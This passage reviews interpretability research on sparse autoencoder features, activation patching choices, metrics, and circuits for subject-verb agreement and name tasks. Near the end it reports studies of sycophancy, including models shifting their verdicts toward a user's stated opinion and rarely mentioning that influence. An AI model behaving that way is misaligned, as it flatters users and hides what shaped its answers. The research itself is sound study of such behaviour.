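An attention head attends to words by comparing queries with keys, so Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find a feature in both that marks the subject of the coming verb. They examined head 5 in layer 5, which carries 56% of the influence of 0:mlp:134 on 5:attn:966 across a relative clause. They trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the head's queries and keys, then ablated each feature in turn from the query at the last word. Ablating any one of 113 features (11%) weakened the connection by more than half.

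The SAE's features were no more likely to have this effect than random directions. When the researchers ablated 1,024 random directions, 119 of them (11.62%) had the same effect, so the 113 features can't be read as a list of features that direct the head's attention. The researchers stopped using the SAE's features. A few of the 113 could still be meaningful, but this test can't distinguish them from the rest.

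The SAEs for queries and keys had reconstructed their data exceptionally well, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether features are useful. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that SAEs fitted to an untrained copy of Pythia-70M explained about as much variance as those fitted to the trained model.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) also supports this. On synthetic data with known features, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. On real activations, SAEs with partly random components scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

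The plural features are better supported than the query features because they separate singular from plural nouns, and swapping their natural values changes the verb. A comparison with random directions of the same length would still be useful. The exhaustive search through the embedding features can't replace it, since most of those features have the same value on both nouns, so patching them can't have any effect.

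SAEs for the heads' value vectors were more informative. Across a relative clause, a single value feature accounted for more than half of the effect in about 54% of the connections between features at different words.

### Templates, single tokens and duplicate features

All four sets of sentences are artificial, and within each set every sentence has the same number of tokens, so a mechanism that depends on sentence length or unusual word order would not show up.

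The score covers only verbs that are single tokens in both forms. This excludes verbs such as "uphold", because Pythia splits "upholds" into "up" and "holds". Solinsky and Pakhomov noticed that Pythia-70M seems to use the same features for the last piece of such verbs as for whole singular verbs. They did not learn how it produces the first piece.

Many of the features also appear to be duplicates. The plural noun features 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829 have almost the same connections to later features, and two features that promote plural verbs, 5:attn:966 and 5:attn:993, are always active together. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that the SAEs split single features into several. If so, the number of features in Pythia's diagrams is a poor guide to how many separate signals for grammatical number the model has, and a signal may be stronger than any one of its features.

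## Whether the chosen features control "is" and "are"

If a set of features controls agreement, patching it should change the verb when the subject's number changes and leave the verb alone when only a distractor noun's number changes. Delisle and Tan tested both in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. For "The key to the cabinet", the patch prompt would be "The keys to the cabinet" and the control prompt "The key to the cabinets". They patched five SAE features at once and counted a patch as successful only if values from the patch prompt switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" and values from the control prompt didn't.

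They chose the five features in two steps. First they set each feature to zero, measured how much this worsened the model's predictions on Wikipedia text, and kept the 50 with the largest effect. Then they built the set of five from these, each time adding the feature that most shifted the model's prediction towards the patch prompt's verb. The test sentences used different templates and words from the sentences used for this selection.

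| Model | Standard ranking | Corrected ranking | Retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The corrected ranking leaves out a small group of misleading features, and the retrained SAE does not learn them. Each figure is an average over three SAEs that differ only in their random seed. When the candidates were random active features instead of the top 50, success was 0% in every model, including Gemma-2-2B.

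The control patch left the preferred verb unchanged on at least 98% of prompts in every condition. In Gemma-2-2B, this is good evidence that the features are specific to the subject, because patching the same features from the other prompt flipped the verb nearly two thirds of the time. It is not evidence of specificity for the standard ranking in GPT-2, because patching those features from either prompt never flipped the verb.

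Counting flips is a strict test. In the teacher example, a patch that moves the metric from −2.0 to −0.4 would count as a failure. Delisle and Tan therefore also doubled the change in each feature. This pushes the feature past its value on the patch prompt, so it is closer to steering than to patching. With the corrected ranking, success rose to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so the features often push the verb in the right direction but not far enough without doubling. With the standard ranking, doubling still gave 0% in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B and 0.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so the standard top 50 in these models apparently contain no usable number feature.

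Where the patches succeeded, patching one feature flipped almost as many verbs as patching five. In Pythia-1.4B, one feature from the corrected ranking flipped 31.8% of the verbs and five flipped 31.9%. In Gemma-2-2B, one flipped 64.5% and five flipped 64.8%. Solinsky and Pakhomov likewise found one dominant feature for grammatical number in Gemma's embeddings.

### Why the top-ranked features did nothing

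In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values, called massive activations, on a few tokens, often the first token of the prompt. Early MLP layers produce these activations, and attention heads attend to the affected tokens by default. Because of these activations, 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the tested models lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

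An SAE learns by reducing squared error, so reconstructing PC1 accurately matters more than anything else. Many sets of features can reconstruct it. Suppose the massive activation is (6, 0, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 6 reconstructs it exactly. So do two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each at strength 5, because their second coordinates cancel. Another training run might arrive at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. The SAEs in this experiment keep the 64 strongest features on each token, and their training loss does not penalize large strengths, so nothing in training favors one of these solutions over the others.

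Features of this kind look very important under ablation. Removing the first feature of the first pair leaves (3, −4, 0), which has a large value in a coordinate that should be 0. To test whether this broken cancellation causes the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each feature that lies outside PC1. In four models, this reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature.

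Patching the same features between paired prompts has almost no effect, because a feature that is active only on the first token usually has the same strength in both prompts. The first token does seem to cause the problem in GPT-2. When Delisle and Tan ignored it while measuring damage, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another training run rose from 5.5% to 70%.

This limits what the 0% results imply about agreement circuits. The standard ranking measures damage to predictions on general text, while Marks and colleagues rank features by their effect on the verb. Their ranking leaves out any feature with the same strength on both prompts. The results are a stronger objection to studies that pick features by general importance and then assume they will control a particular behaviour well.

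### Features that recur in another training run

If a feature reflects something in the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find it again. Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared if the other SAE has a direction whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no such match, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. One would expect the important features to match more often, since the model and the data should constrain them more tightly.

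The correction for an existing SAE is to drop every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more, which removes only 0.7 to 3.9% of the active features. The alternative is to subtract the PC1 component from the activations before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In GPT-2, the first method raised the shared portion of the top 50 from 5.5% to 77.5%, and the second raised it to 73%.

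Gemma-2-2B hardly needed either correction, because 87% of its top 50 features were already shared. In Pythia-70M, the top 50 features were shared about as often as the rest of the dictionary (47.5% versus 47.0%). Marks and colleagues traced their circuits in these two models, which are therefore among the less affected.

In a more demanding test, Delisle and Tan replaced the five chosen number features with their closest matches from another SAE and patched those instead. After the correction, the success rates changed by only about half a percentage point, so the separately trained SAEs had learned features with nearly the same effect.

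Features can recur in another run without controlling the verb. In Pythia-160M, the selected features had matches with an average cosine of 0.97 under the corrected ranking, but patching them never flipped a verb. This may be because the researchers patched only the last token, which they did in no other model, and information about the subject's number may not have reached that token by the middle layer.

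Part of the instability comes from setting features to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a feature's strength with another value it takes when active, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 were shared without any correction. In Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% were, so a better replacement value doesn't solve the problem in every model. The corrections mostly affect the top of the ranking. Across the whole dictionary, between a third and just over half of the features still had no match in a second run.

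Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model and need no second network. The neurons that matter for agreement can even stay mostly the same while the model is still learning. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* identifies the smallest set of top-ranked neurons at the subject that accounts for at least half of agreement, and does so at several points in the training of Pythia-1B. At step 18,000 the set had 21 neurons, and 18 of them were still in the set when training ended at step 143,000.

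### Choosing features by correlation or by estimated effect

Researchers often look for features whose strength correlates with an output across ordinary prompts, and then steer or ablate them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares this approach with choosing features by their estimated effect on the output, calculated as in attribution patching. It tests GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks. These include naming a country's language, simple arithmetic and the names task, but not agreement.

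In general, correlations alone provably can't determine the effect of an intervention. For example, suppose two coordinates are equal on every prompt and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. Similarly, if a feature for the final "s" always occurs together with a feature for plural nouns, it could predict whether the model chooses "is" or "are" without affecting that choice.

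In one illustration from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the top feature in a statistical ranking to zero barely changed this probability, while setting the 23rd feature to zero raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues selected this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

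In tests on many features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change for 91 to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had some effect, depending on the model. A linear probe, fitted to each feature's activity at the last token, did so for 17 to 35%. The probe scored lower than random guessing would because the scoring counts a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe often predicted no change for features that were active only on earlier tokens. Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects.

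Guo and colleagues also tested how accurate the gradient estimate is at different steering strengths. When they steered by a feature's highest observed strength, the estimate had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that amount, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most of them. Natural patches between "teacher" and "teachers" should usually change a feature by no more than its highest observed strength, though the gradient failures described earlier can also occur in that range.

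To compare selection methods on new prompts, they chose sets of up to ten features per task and ablated each set. The sets chosen by estimated effect changed the answer's probability more than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, for every combination of model and task. In three of the four models, they also had a larger average effect than the sets chosen by the more elaborate statistical ranking. However, the measure is the absolute size of the change, so it doesn't distinguish a set that controls the answer from one that damages the model. The comparison also lacks control prompts like those in the agreement test.

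Correlations are still useful for finding candidate features, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, if a real intervention follows, as in Solinsky and Pakhomov's study.

### Whether the effects of single features add up

A list of features with individual scores is much more useful if the scores predict what happens when several features change together. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this on six tasks, including subject-verb agreement, in three models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token position. They removed random subsets of these features, keeping the SAE error and all other features fixed, and recorded the metric each time.

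They then fitted an additive model to 256 of these subsets and tested it on another 128:

metric ≈ constant + sum of the effects of the features that remain

unexplained share = mean squared error of the prediction / variance of the metric

If the effects add up, the unexplained share is 0. The best additive model leaves a third of the variance unexplained for two features in the earlier OR arrangement, where either one is enough, and the same share in the AND arrangement, where both are needed.

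The later layers alone could produce some additivity, whatever directions a researcher chooses. As a control, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature contributions with random mixtures that had the same total and spanned the same space. The table gives the median results for agreement.

| Model | Unexplained, SAE features | Unexplained, random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.3% | 7.6% |
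| Mistral 7B | 2.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 7.0% |

The SAE features were more additive than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and task. This counts in their favour because the comparison holds the activation, the subspace and the rest of the model constant. Later layers process the features more independently of one another than they process arbitrary parts of the activation.

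Even so, for agreement the additive model predicted the wrong sign for the change in the metric on 8 to 12% of the test subsets. Adding a term for every pair of features reduced this to about 5 or 6%. Because adding up single scores can pick a slightly worse combination of features than the one that favours "are" most, researchers looking for the best combination should test the promising ones directly.

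The features' location may partly explain the favourable agreement results. All 16 were at the same token and in a fairly late layer, so the experiment would miss two features in different layers that can replace each other. Ma and colleagues examined several depths for three other tasks and usually found larger unexplained shares in earlier layers. In Mistral 7B, the unexplained share for a simple copying task was 17.7% at layer 8 and 2.0% at layer 24. The random mixtures mostly showed the same trend, so the amount of computation remaining after the patch accounts for much of it.

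Effects added up much less well when features in different layers changed at once. In a steering experiment, Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published feature directions, each in a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and measured accuracy on a set of exam questions. The additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including terms for pairs of features reduced this to 39%. Circuits also combine features from many layers, so the low figures for agreement at a single layer can't be assumed to apply to a whole circuit.

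### The MIB benchmark

Methods are hard to compare when each study uses its own prompts and scores, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers the names task, arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question and facts about cities, but not subject-verb agreement. Its four language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

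One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness for circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, and computes two scores. The area under the faithfulness curve is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that beat the full model by leaving out components that work against the right answer. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better.

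The version of EAP-IG that averages gradients between the two inputs did best overall. On the names task in GPT-2 small, its circuits had a distance of 0.03 from the model's behaviour, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Plain EAP also scored 0.03, and exact patching of each connection scored 0.02. In Qwen 2.5, however, exact patching scored 0.49 and EAP-IG scored 0.02.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse than an estimate of it because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. They also point out that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together, which is what the benchmark tests. Methods that score whole components instead of connections did poorly, partly because the benchmark counts a component as equivalent to all its outgoing connections.

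Later entries improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. One team averaged the scores of four methods and raised the area under the curve on the names task in GPT-2 small from 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.43. Another resampled the data and dropped connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. This helped its circuits match the model closely on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B its circuit's distance from the model was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. No method was best in every case. In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that relevance patching was the best attribution method on MIB.

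The other part of the benchmark is about finding the units that carry a particular piece of information. Suppose a researcher patches the features for a city's continent from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris. The model should then answer "Asia" when asked about the continent, but still answer "French" when asked about the language. Half of the test prompts about cities ask for the attribute that the patch targets, and the other half ask for a different one. Patches that change too much score worse on the second half, as they do on the control prompts for agreement.

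Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions from the answers that correct patches should produce. The other methods use the same answers to select existing units, such as coordinates of the vector or SAE features. The table shows the percentage of patches that gave the expected answer, averaged over layers.

| Information and model | DAS | Coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
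|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city, Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Position of the right option, Gemma 2 2B | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Carried digit in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

SAE features were generally no better than plain coordinates and were often worse. DAS does better than both, so there are evidently useful directions that the SAE's features don't capture well.

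### The case for SAE features

SAE features are meant to be interpretable, and their defenders can object that MIB doesn't measure this. Its score depends only on the model's answers, so many coordinates that nobody can describe can score as well as a few readable features. Marks and colleagues judged features by the size of the circuit and by how well people could interpret its parts, and features did better than coordinates on both measures. The two results are compatible because a large set of coordinates can control an answer even if people can't interpret them.

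DAS also requires researchers to specify in advance the variable they are looking for. An SAE learns its features without labels, so a researcher can discover something unexpected, as Marks and colleagues did when they found gender-related features in a classifier of professions. In the 2025 competition, a nonlinear extension of DAS raised the score for a city's continent in Llama 3.1 8B from 75 to 83, but Arad and colleagues caution that such flexible supervised methods may be able to find any variable, including ones that the model doesn't contain.

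The instability that Delisle and Tan found also depends on how researchers train the SAE. In the example with the massive activation, one feature needs a strength of 6, while the pair needs a total of 10. The older type of SAE penalises the total strength, so it favours the single feature. With this type, 95 to 100% of the top 50 features recurred in all eight models tested. Adding the penalty to the newer type in GPT-2 raised the figure from 6% to 95%, while reconstruction accuracy and the number of active features changed by less than 1%.

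A related problem is that when PC1 dominates the variance, an SAE can get a very good reconstruction score while reconstructing everything else badly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The widely used public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope seem to avoid this problem, since their error outside PC1 was typically only 2 to 5% larger than the reported error. Marks and colleagues used Gemma Scope for their circuits in Gemma-2-2B. These figures measure only reconstruction, not whether the most important features in those collections would recur.

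The neurons inside MLP layers are the strongest alternative to SAE features on agreement. Arora and colleagues used them to build equally small circuits. MIB doesn't include them, since its "neurons" are coordinates of residual stream vectors and attention outputs. Delisle and Tan patched only SAE features. A direct comparison would patch a few of each from the same subject and distractor prompts, and count how often each set changes "is" to "are" only when it should.

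## How the second prompt and the metric change the result

In most studies of subject-verb agreement, the second prompt changes only the subject's number, and the metric compares singular and plural verbs. On other tasks researchers have more options, and their choices partly determine which components they find. The best-studied example is indirect object identification, the names task on which researchers have tested many patching methods.

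### The circuit for indirect object identification

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. The model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one.

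They described a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Four stages matter here.

- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") bring this signal to the last word, where it keeps later heads from attending to "John".
- Name movers attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.
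- Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to.

The other two groups are previous-token heads, which the induction heads rely on, and backup heads, which take over if the name movers fail.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, 87% of the logit difference remained. They took these averages from sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". In the task's own sentences, one name always occurs twice, so averages over them would have preserved that information.

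### Six patch prompts for the same four heads

The S-inhibition heads could be marking the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (the second name in the sentence). To find out which, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentences and patched all four heads together, using six kinds of patch prompt.

| Names in the patch prompt | Repeated name | Where it first occurs | Logit difference after the patch |
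|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (unchanged) | John | Second | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Unrelated | Second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | John | First | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | Unrelated | First | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | First | −3.16 |

The heads carry both signals, and the effects are roughly additive. The place has more than twice the effect of the name. The patch prompt in the second row keeps the repeated name in the same place, so a researcher who used only that row would have measured a drop of 1.1 and missed the heads' main function.

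The choice of second prompt determines whether patching the duplicate-token and induction heads has a large effect. Patching them from prompts with the names in different positions caused a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads did, compared with less than 8% for prompts with different names in the same positions.

Something can also stay fixed across a whole set of sentences. In the names task, the indirect object occurs only once before the blank. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names were repeated. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. They had predicted this confusion from the circuit, but the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". Neither the original sentences nor the ones with three names could have revealed this.

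### Random noise instead of another name

A researcher can also add random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's key words instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing the words. They patched in the denoising direction, so a positive effect means a component's original value helped restore the original answer.

An experiment on GPT-2 small altered only the second "John", either replacing it with "Mary" or adding noise to it. Each head was patched on 500 prompts and counted as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. The table shows how many of the main heads in each group were found with each alteration.

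| Change | Metric | Duplicate-token (of 2) | Induction (of 2) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Name movers (of 3) | Negative name movers (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Logit difference | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "Mary" | Probability | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "Mary" | KL divergence | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Noise | Probability | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
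| Noise | KL divergence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No combination of altered prompt and metric revealed more than 8 of the circuit's 26 heads, so patching single heads with one kind of altered prompt would have missed most of them. Using noise revealed one head that replacement missed, but with two of the metrics it missed two heads that replacement revealed.

With those two metrics, noise also made L0H10, a first-layer head that helps detect the repeated name, appear to harm the model's performance. This head normally attends from the second "John" to the first. Zhang and Nanda found that this pattern largely disappears under noise, probably because a head in the first layer reads the noisy embedding directly.

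They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training. The noise is about three times as large as the normal variation between embeddings. If embeddings vary around zero, only about a tenth of the noisy vector's squared length comes from the original word, and the result doesn't resemble the embedding of any real word. Both methods patch in a normal value, but with noise the rest of the run is abnormal.

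The name movers provide some evidence for this. On the original sentences, they put 58% of their attention on "Mary". After the replacement, the pattern was the same with the names swapped, but after noise they put 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John". This alone is weak evidence, because a model that works normally but has no information about which name was repeated should also split its attention evenly. Restoring the S-inhibition heads gave stronger evidence. It brought back 104% of the lost logit difference after replacement but only 49% after noise, so noise had also disrupted something besides those heads' signal.

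On the task with years, which uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", replacement found five heads and noise found eight when the metric was the logit difference. Only three heads were in both sets. Four of the five heads from replacement also appear in earlier studies that used more elaborate methods.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing a word with a similar one where possible, and using noise only if no similar word with the same number of tokens is available. The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise, the model can still give the right answer.

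### Which word to replace

Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" leaves the first two names and their positions unchanged. The altered run still contains everything needed to output "Mary" except the signal about which name to avoid. The S-inhibition heads carry that signal, so this replacement makes them easier to detect. Using it, Zhang and Nanda found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers.

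The next altered prompt kept the second "John" but replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". With the logit difference, patching now found all three name movers and both negative ones, but no S-inhibition heads. Patching copied activations from the original prompt into the altered one, where "Mary" no longer occurs. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' signal about where to look therefore only directs the name movers to some other name. Only a head whose own output contains "Mary" can restore the answer.

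A study that used only one of these prompts would give a misleading account of how the model does the task, even though neither result is wrong. Zhang and Nanda therefore advise changing different words in turn.

### Where a model recalls a fact

The choice between noise and replacement also affects a well-known claim about factual recall. In 2022, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and concluded that the model recalls the fact mainly in middle MLP layers, at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of facts, such as which cities the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple are in. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher when they added noise than when they replaced the subject with the other one in the pair, and with replacement it hardly stood out.

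Part of the gap may arise because noise removes more information than replacement does. The Kinkakuji Temple is also a landmark in a city, so replacing the subject with it can't reveal components that represent only what kind of thing the subject is. Noise removes this information along with the name, and restoring an MLP layer may bring back both.

Replacement sometimes gives the higher peak, however. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it concentrated the effects up to four times more sharply than noise did.

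The metric affected the claim about the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at that token and divided the sum by the effects at the subject's middle tokens.

| Change | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With probability, the last token is clearly the most important. With the logit difference, it has only a small lead or none.

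Another part of the original result came from patching several adjacent layers together. With noise and probability, patching five layers at once gave a peak 1.75 times as high as summing their separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched single layers, they found a weak peak or none. The layers may produce the effect jointly, but these results don't support locating the fact in any one of them.

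### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

Measuring effects by probability can miss components with negative effects. After Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the model gave the original answer, "Mary", a probability of only 0.03. Since a probability can't fall below zero, no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A negative head had to lower it by about 0.027, to about 0.003, to be detected. The negative name mover L11H10 lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected.

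When the researchers replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" was 0.0005. It had almost no room to fall, so the probability metric detected neither negative head. With noise, the probability was 0.13, and the metric detected both. The logit difference has no lower limit, and it still detected both heads when the names were replaced.

Probability also distorts positive effects, because the same increase in a logit changes the probability by different amounts depending on where the probability started. The table shows this for a component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit and leaves all other logits unchanged.

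| Probability before | Probability after | Change in log probability | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.99 | 2 |
| 20% | 65% | 1.18 | 2 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.01 | 2 |

The same contribution looks about 35 times as large in the second row as in the first when measured in percentage points. The log probability works well for improbable answers but hardly changes once the answer's probability is close to 1.

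Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, although a patch can raise it just by damaging the model. The logit difference also doesn't measure how probable the two answers are overall. A difference of 3 means "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John", whether the two names together have a probability of 90% or 0.01%. *Beyond Patching* therefore also reports the difference between the two probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts. Comparing only two words, whether names or verbs, can also miss effects on other possible answers.

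KL divergence compares the whole output, so it counts both helpful and harmful changes, whether or not they relate to the task. Even so, it did not detect either negative name mover when Zhang and Nanda replaced the first two names. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics because they fail in different ways and take little time to compute. A result is better supported when several metrics agree on it.

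### How much the choices matter together

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies many reasonable choices in how to find a circuit for the names task in GPT-2 small, including the altered prompts, the metric, the circuit size and the random seed. Its instability score, which is higher when circuits differ more, was 0.27 for these circuits and 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The circuits were therefore more alike than random ones, but less alike than one would expect if every reasonable method found the same mechanism.

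In other cases the choice matters less. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) looks for the circuits that ESM-3, a protein sequence model, uses to identify repeated segments. Several ways of altering the sequence led to the same core mechanism, and the resulting circuits differed mainly in how many components they needed.

A related experiment suggests that the second set of prompts should at least share the format of the first. *CircuitSteer* (2026) selects features in Gemma-2-2B by comparing how often they are active on two sets of prompts. For toxic text, replacing the second set with ordinary web text produced a circuit that shared few connections with the original (a Jaccard index of 0.07), but steering with the features still worked. For sycophancy, tested with multiple-choice questions, the method failed completely with ordinary text because the comparison could no longer separate features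 for sycophancy from features for the multiple-choice format.

### Swapping the letters or the answers

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must work out which option is right and then output its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied these steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One of their questions is "This object is white. What color is this object?", followed by four options. They altered it in two ways.

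| Prompt | First option | Second option | Right letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (A) white | (B) grey | A |
| Letters swapped | (B) white | (A) grey | B |
| Answers swapped | (A) grey | (B) white | B |

Swapping the letters and swapping the answers both change the correct letter from A to B. Swapping the letters keeps the correct answer in first position, so patching can't detect a signal for "the first option is correct". Swapping the answers changes both the position and the letter of the correct answer, so patching can't distinguish a signal for the position from one for the letter. Neither swap changes the question or the set of answers, so neither can show how the model works out that "white" is correct. That would take a second prompt with a different question, such as one in which the object is grey.

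Wong and colleagues trained classifiers on school science questions to identify the correct option from the residual stream, then tested them on prompts with reassigned letters. In the middle layers, right after the last option, the classifiers could still identify the correct option's place in the list but not its letter. In late layers, near the point where the model gives its answer, they could identify the letter but not the place. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option and later find its letter. Without the reassigned letters, the two stages would have looked the same, because the first option would always have been A.

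The patching experiments support only the second stage. Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the residual stream that the classifiers use and measured how much of the original letter's logit returned. The effect was close to zero right after the options and became large only at the opening bracket, just before the model gives the letter.

A signal for the place would be the same in both prompts when only the letters are swapped, so a zero effect right after the options means little. Swapping the answers changes the place, so the zero effect there suggests that this signal doesn't control the answer by itself, though the model might still use it together with copies at other tokens. The evidence for the early stage therefore comes mainly from classifiers, which can detect information that the model doesn't use.

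What the two prompts have in common also affects how to read another result from Wong and colleagues. They patched a direction that marks whether an option is right, at the line break after each option. With swapped letters in Llama, copying its value from "white" to "white" restored −1% of the logit, while copying it from option A to option A restored 87%. In Qwen, the figures were 5% and 45%. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction is tied to the letter, but a direction that only meant "this option is right" would give the same results. "White" is the right answer in both prompts, so its value should be about the same in both, and copying it should do nothing. Copying from A to A marks "grey" as right, which leads the model to answer A.

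### A suggestion that makes one prompt longer

All of these pairs match token by token, but many interesting changes to a prompt add or remove text. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) compares runs with and without written reasoning, and measures how far patching moves the outputs of one run toward those of the other. The texts in such a pair differ in length and wording as well as in whether they include reasoning, so a difference in an activation could come from any of these.

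In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's opinion influences a model. They gave Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. One version of each prompt also contained the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." Adding this sentence reduced agreement with the community's verdicts from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. A search of 500 responses from each model found mentions of the suggestion in only 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's.

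Two responses to the same prompt can differ by chance, so Im and colleagues held the response fixed. They ran the model on the same written response after each version of the prompt, and compared the probabilities it gave for the next word at every point. The score is

recovery = 1 − (average KL divergence from the target outputs after the patch / average KL divergence before it)

The target outputs are the model's outputs on the other version of the prompt. A patch that lowers the average divergence from 0.10 to 0.08 has a recovery of 20%.

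To find places worth patching, the researchers trained a small network to edit the residual stream in a middle layer so that the outputs matched the target. They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each edit mattered. The important edits were often at spaces, line breaks and punctuation, or at words in the final question. When the researchers removed single edits, the effects had a median correlation with these estimates of 0.58 in Gemma and 0.68 in DeepSeek. For relevance patching, which did well on agreement, the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.16.

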